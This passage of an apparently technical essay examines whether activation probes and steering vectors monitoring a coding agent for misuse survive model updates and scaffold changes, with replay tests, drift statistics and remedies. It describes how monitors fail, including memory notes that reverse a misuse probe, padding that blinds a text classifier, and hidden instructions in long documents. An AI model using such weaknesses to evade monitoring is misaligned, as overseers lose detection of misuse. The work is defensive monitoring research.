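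Checking AUROC alone would miss many failures. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze both the probe and its threshold. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. After another Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUROC. Every public update in the main comparison would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

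In the notation used earlier, a model update changes f and a scaffold change changes x. After an update, researchers can give both models the same prompt and match their activations token by token. Duan used these matched activations to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Without any labels, the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. In Shire and Kim's tests of one version of the map, false alarms were still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

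After a scaffold change, this matching works only for text that appears in both versions, such as the user's request. A web page found with the new search tool has no counterpart in the old scaffold.

Some model updates also change the scaffold. In three of Shire and Kim's pairs, the chat format or default system text changed along with the weights. After these updates, the probe flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many safe prompts that merely sound harmful. In six pairs where the format stayed the same, the ratio ranged from 0.27 to 2.2. The comparison can't separate the effects of the scaffold and the weights, but it is a good reason to record the prompt format whenever a model changes.

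### Replaying a reference set

Before testing anything, the company should write down what each finding claims, which inputs it applies to, and what result would lead the company to drop it. It then needs a reference set of complete tasks, both harmful and harmless, with the exact text of every run. If the tasks are split into sets for fitting, setting thresholds and testing, all variants of a task should go in the same set. In one benchmark that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data.

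An exact replay feeds the old transcripts to the model unchanged. The scores should match the old ones, apart from rounding. If they don't, something other than the scaffold's text has changed, perhaps the weights or the code that reads the activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes how this code can easily go wrong. In vLLM, a program for serving language models, some models' layers output the residual stream in two parts, and simple reading code would pass only the feedforward part to the probe. Small numerical differences matter much less. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two kinds of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but false-alarm rates had a relative difference of less than 0.3%.

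A fixed-action replay keeps the agent's old actions and their results but puts the new instructions and tool descriptions around them. This isolates the effect of the added text but misses whatever the agent would do differently with its new tools.

A free rerun lets the agent attempt the tasks again in the new scaffold. The resulting text is realistic, but the new runs diverge from the old ones, so someone has to label them again. For example, an agent that could only describe an attack before may now find working code for it online.

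### What a drift test can miss

Comparing the old and new distributions of activations or scores requires no labels, but it isn't enough to judge whether a probe's false-alarm rate has changed substantially. A common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the shares of old and new cases that fall below the same score. Shire and Kim applied it to the probe's scores on harmless prompts before and after updates. The test flagged 96.6% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, but it also flagged 45.7% of the cases where the rate hadn't changed that much. The largest gap can be anywhere in the distribution, whereas false alarms at this threshold depend on the top 1% of scores.

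Comparing whole activations is an even less specific test, because new instructions can shift them in directions the probe ignores. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the probe still works. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the CKA similarity of the activations was at least 0.993 in every tested layer, yet the probe's false alarms roughly tripled.

A more useful check estimates the false-alarm rate itself. If T is the threshold, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless cases before (0) and after (1) the change, then

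estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Suppose the threshold is 0, the mean rises from −1 to −0.9 and the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The estimated rate then rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. If only the mean changed, it would rise to just 3.6%. In Shire and Kim's data, this check caught 91.8% of the damaging changes and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. Simply counting how many stored harmless prompts the probe now flagged worked about as well.

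These checks on harmless cases can't detect a change in the scores of harmful ones, and mixed live traffic doesn't help much. Suppose 1% of tasks are harmful, and a new memory file moves their scores from the top of the range to the bottom without affecting the harmless tasks. The probe now scores harmful tasks below nearly all harmless ones, but the overall score distributions differ by at most one percentage point. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 37,000 tasks from each scaffold for that gap to be significant at the 5% level. If half the tasks were harmful and the two classes exactly swapped scores, the overall distribution would stay the same, and no sample would be large enough to detect the change.

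### Ranking, threshold and causal effect

The company therefore needs labelled harmful cases from the new scaffold. It can use these to measure AUROC and, separately, the detection and false-alarm rates at the old threshold. If only the rates have changed, a new threshold may be enough, but not if AUROC has fallen. The company also needs results for each topic and source, because a good average can hide a reversal in one group.

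For the steering vector, the company should repeat the intervention in the new scaffold, compare it with random vectors of the same length, and follow each run to its end. Testing only the next token would miss an agent that reaches the same action two steps later. Repairing a probe also doesn't repair a steering vector. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models by rotating one model's activations onto another's, but their preliminary attempts to write rotated activations back into a model failed.

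Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline shows whether reading the activations is worthwhile. On 4,000-token documents with hidden instructions, Alpman and Altun's probes, trained on short text, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84. Text classifiers can be fragile too. In another of their tests, adding 100 harmless words lowered a small text classifier's attack detection rate by 84 percentage points and the transferred probe's by only 3. The baseline therefore has to be tested under the same new scaffold as the probe.

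Gao points out that the activations are computed from the text, so an unlimited text classifier with the full input could always match a probe. A probe that beats the text baseline has extracted something the baseline didn't, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model holds information absent from its input. A tie between the two doesn't prove that the probe only detects words.

### The coding agent, one change at a time

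The table lists the most important checks for each change. An exact replay comes before all of them.

| Change | Findings at risk | Test to rerun | Data needed | Result that retires the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The probe's threshold and ranking; the vector's effect on tool choice | Free rerun, with a text baseline; steering at search and shell decisions | Harmless and harmful tasks with searches, including harmless security research | The probe does worse than the baseline at the same false-alarm rate; the vector does no better than random ones |
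| Memory file | The meaning of both directions | The same tasks with no notes, neutral notes and notes on the topic | Labelled tasks on every topic the notes cover | AUROC is clearly below 0.5 on a topic, or steering has the opposite effect |
| Retries | The false-alarm rate per task; the vector's effect on the final outcome | Complete tasks, scored by their highest alarm score | Independent tasks run with every retry | No threshold meets the budget and catches enough misuse; the unwanted command runs as often with the vector as without |

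This example uses invented numbers to show how the checks might turn out. The company has 800 harmless tasks, half for setting thresholds and half for testing, and 100 harmful ones for testing. After it adds web search, the old threshold flags 32 of the 400 harmless test tasks instead of 4, though AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. In most of the new false alarms, the agent had opened a page about software vulnerabilities. Resetting the threshold reduces the false alarms to 2, but the probe now catches 55 harmful tasks instead of 80. A text classifier with the same number of false alarms catches 72. The company should drop the claim that this probe is a good misuse monitor for tasks with web search, but it can still claim that misuse is decodable from the activations.

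The steering vector cuts unwanted shell commands from 30% of questions to 8%, while random vectors leave the rate at 29%. But it also cuts necessary searches from 90% to 60%, which a test of shell commands alone would have missed. The original claim still holds because the vector still reduces unwanted shell commands, but the company can't claim that it doesn't affect the use of other tools.

Suppose the company refits the probe on tasks with web search before it adds the memory file. Adding the file hardly changes the new probe's scores on harmless tasks, so a drift test detects no problem. AUROC is 0.93 across all labelled tasks, but 0.30 on 60 tasks whose notes describe break-ins as routine work. Half of these 60 tasks are harmful, and the probe tends to score them below the harmless ones. The company should retire the probe for tasks with such notes. It can't simply reverse the sign of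 the probe's scores, because the probe still works on other tasks. If neutral notes of the same length don't cause the reversal, the likely cause is the notes' content.

Retries can raise the error rate per task even when the scores of each attempt stay the same. With three independent attempts, a 1% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes about 3% per task. Retries weaken the vector's protection even more. If it blocks an unwanted command in 80% of attempts, and the scaffold tries up to three times until a command runs, the unwanted command runs in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of tasks. The claim about a single decision still holds, but the company can't rely on the vector to prevent the command.

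### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which test failed, and the cheapest one isn't always enough.

| Remedy | Main cost | When it makes sense | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Running known harmless tasks again | The ranking has survived | Good for false alarms after model updates; weaker for detection |
| Refitted probe | Labelled runs from the new scaffold | The information is still decodable | Good after model updates; uncertain on long conversations |
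| Training across many scaffolds | Building and labelling many kinds of run | The scaffold changes often | Encouraging but indirect |
| Language model for uncertain cases | Another model call for each such case | The probe's errors have middling scores | Promising on long single requests |
| No claim yet | Less monitoring, or more human review | There are too few independent cases | Follows from the sampling arithmetic |

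In nine cases where Shire and Kim reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts, the false alarm rate returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. The detection rate may not recover, though. For the Mistral update that caused 15% false alarms, detection was 35.1% at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports less consistent results after fine-tuning. A new threshold improved accuracy in eight of twelve tests on Llama and reduced it in four. In a separate test, the false alarm rate ranged from 4% to 9% against a target of 5%. The harmless prompts used to reset the threshold also have to resemble current traffic.

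Refitting is often practical if the company has kept its labelled text, which it can place inside the new scaffold. Those examples won't cover what the agent does with new tools, so the company still needs some new labels. The text baseline can help show whether the refitted probe has only learned the new wording, as may have happened in the conversation experiments.

Training probes across many scaffolds could prevent some failures instead of repairing them. Reflection AI's probe benefited from broader data, but the researchers varied users, tasks and sources as well as scaffolds. *Harness-S* (2026) is a distant analogy because it concerns training agents, not probes. Agents trained on a fixed mix of scaffolds did worse in two unfamiliar ones than agents trained with the paper's method, though the latter also lost performance there. Variety alone may not be enough, and training probes on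 long runs takes a lot of compute.

Changing how the probe reads activations is another option. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to a fixed set of anchor examples:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, usually 300 or 600. The main version joins the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, and a linear probe then takes the resulting list as input. The method was designed for moving probes between models, but some tests kept the model fixed. Probes trained to predict whether a model would solve competition problems from the MATH dataset were tested on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. The anchored probe reached an AUROC of 75.3 out of 100, and the standard probe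 reached 63.0. On safety monitoring, which is closer to the coding agent's misuse probe, the anchored probe did no better on average (77.9 against 78.3).

Bakker and Louizos also ran the test most like a scaffold change, shortening the prompt format while keeping the model and questions the same. When the probes had to identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, standard probes lost 11.1 AUROC points and anchored probes lost 8.1. Anchoring helped a little, but a company that switched to it would still have to retest after every change. The size of the standard probes' loss is also concerning because the new format added no tools, memory or history.

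Passing uncertain cases to a language model worked well with the Gemini probes, but it wouldn't help with the memory-file reversal, where the probe can give harmful tasks scores too low to count as uncertain. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring tasks would catch some of these. Gao suggests that probes, which take little compute, could serve in such a cascade, but didn't measure the resources needed for review or the harm from wrongly blocked actions, so the savings are unknown.

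If the company has only 40 independent harmless tasks with web search, and a 1% budget requires 299, it should not make a claim yet. It can keep recording the probe's scores while a text monitor or human reviewers decide what to stop.
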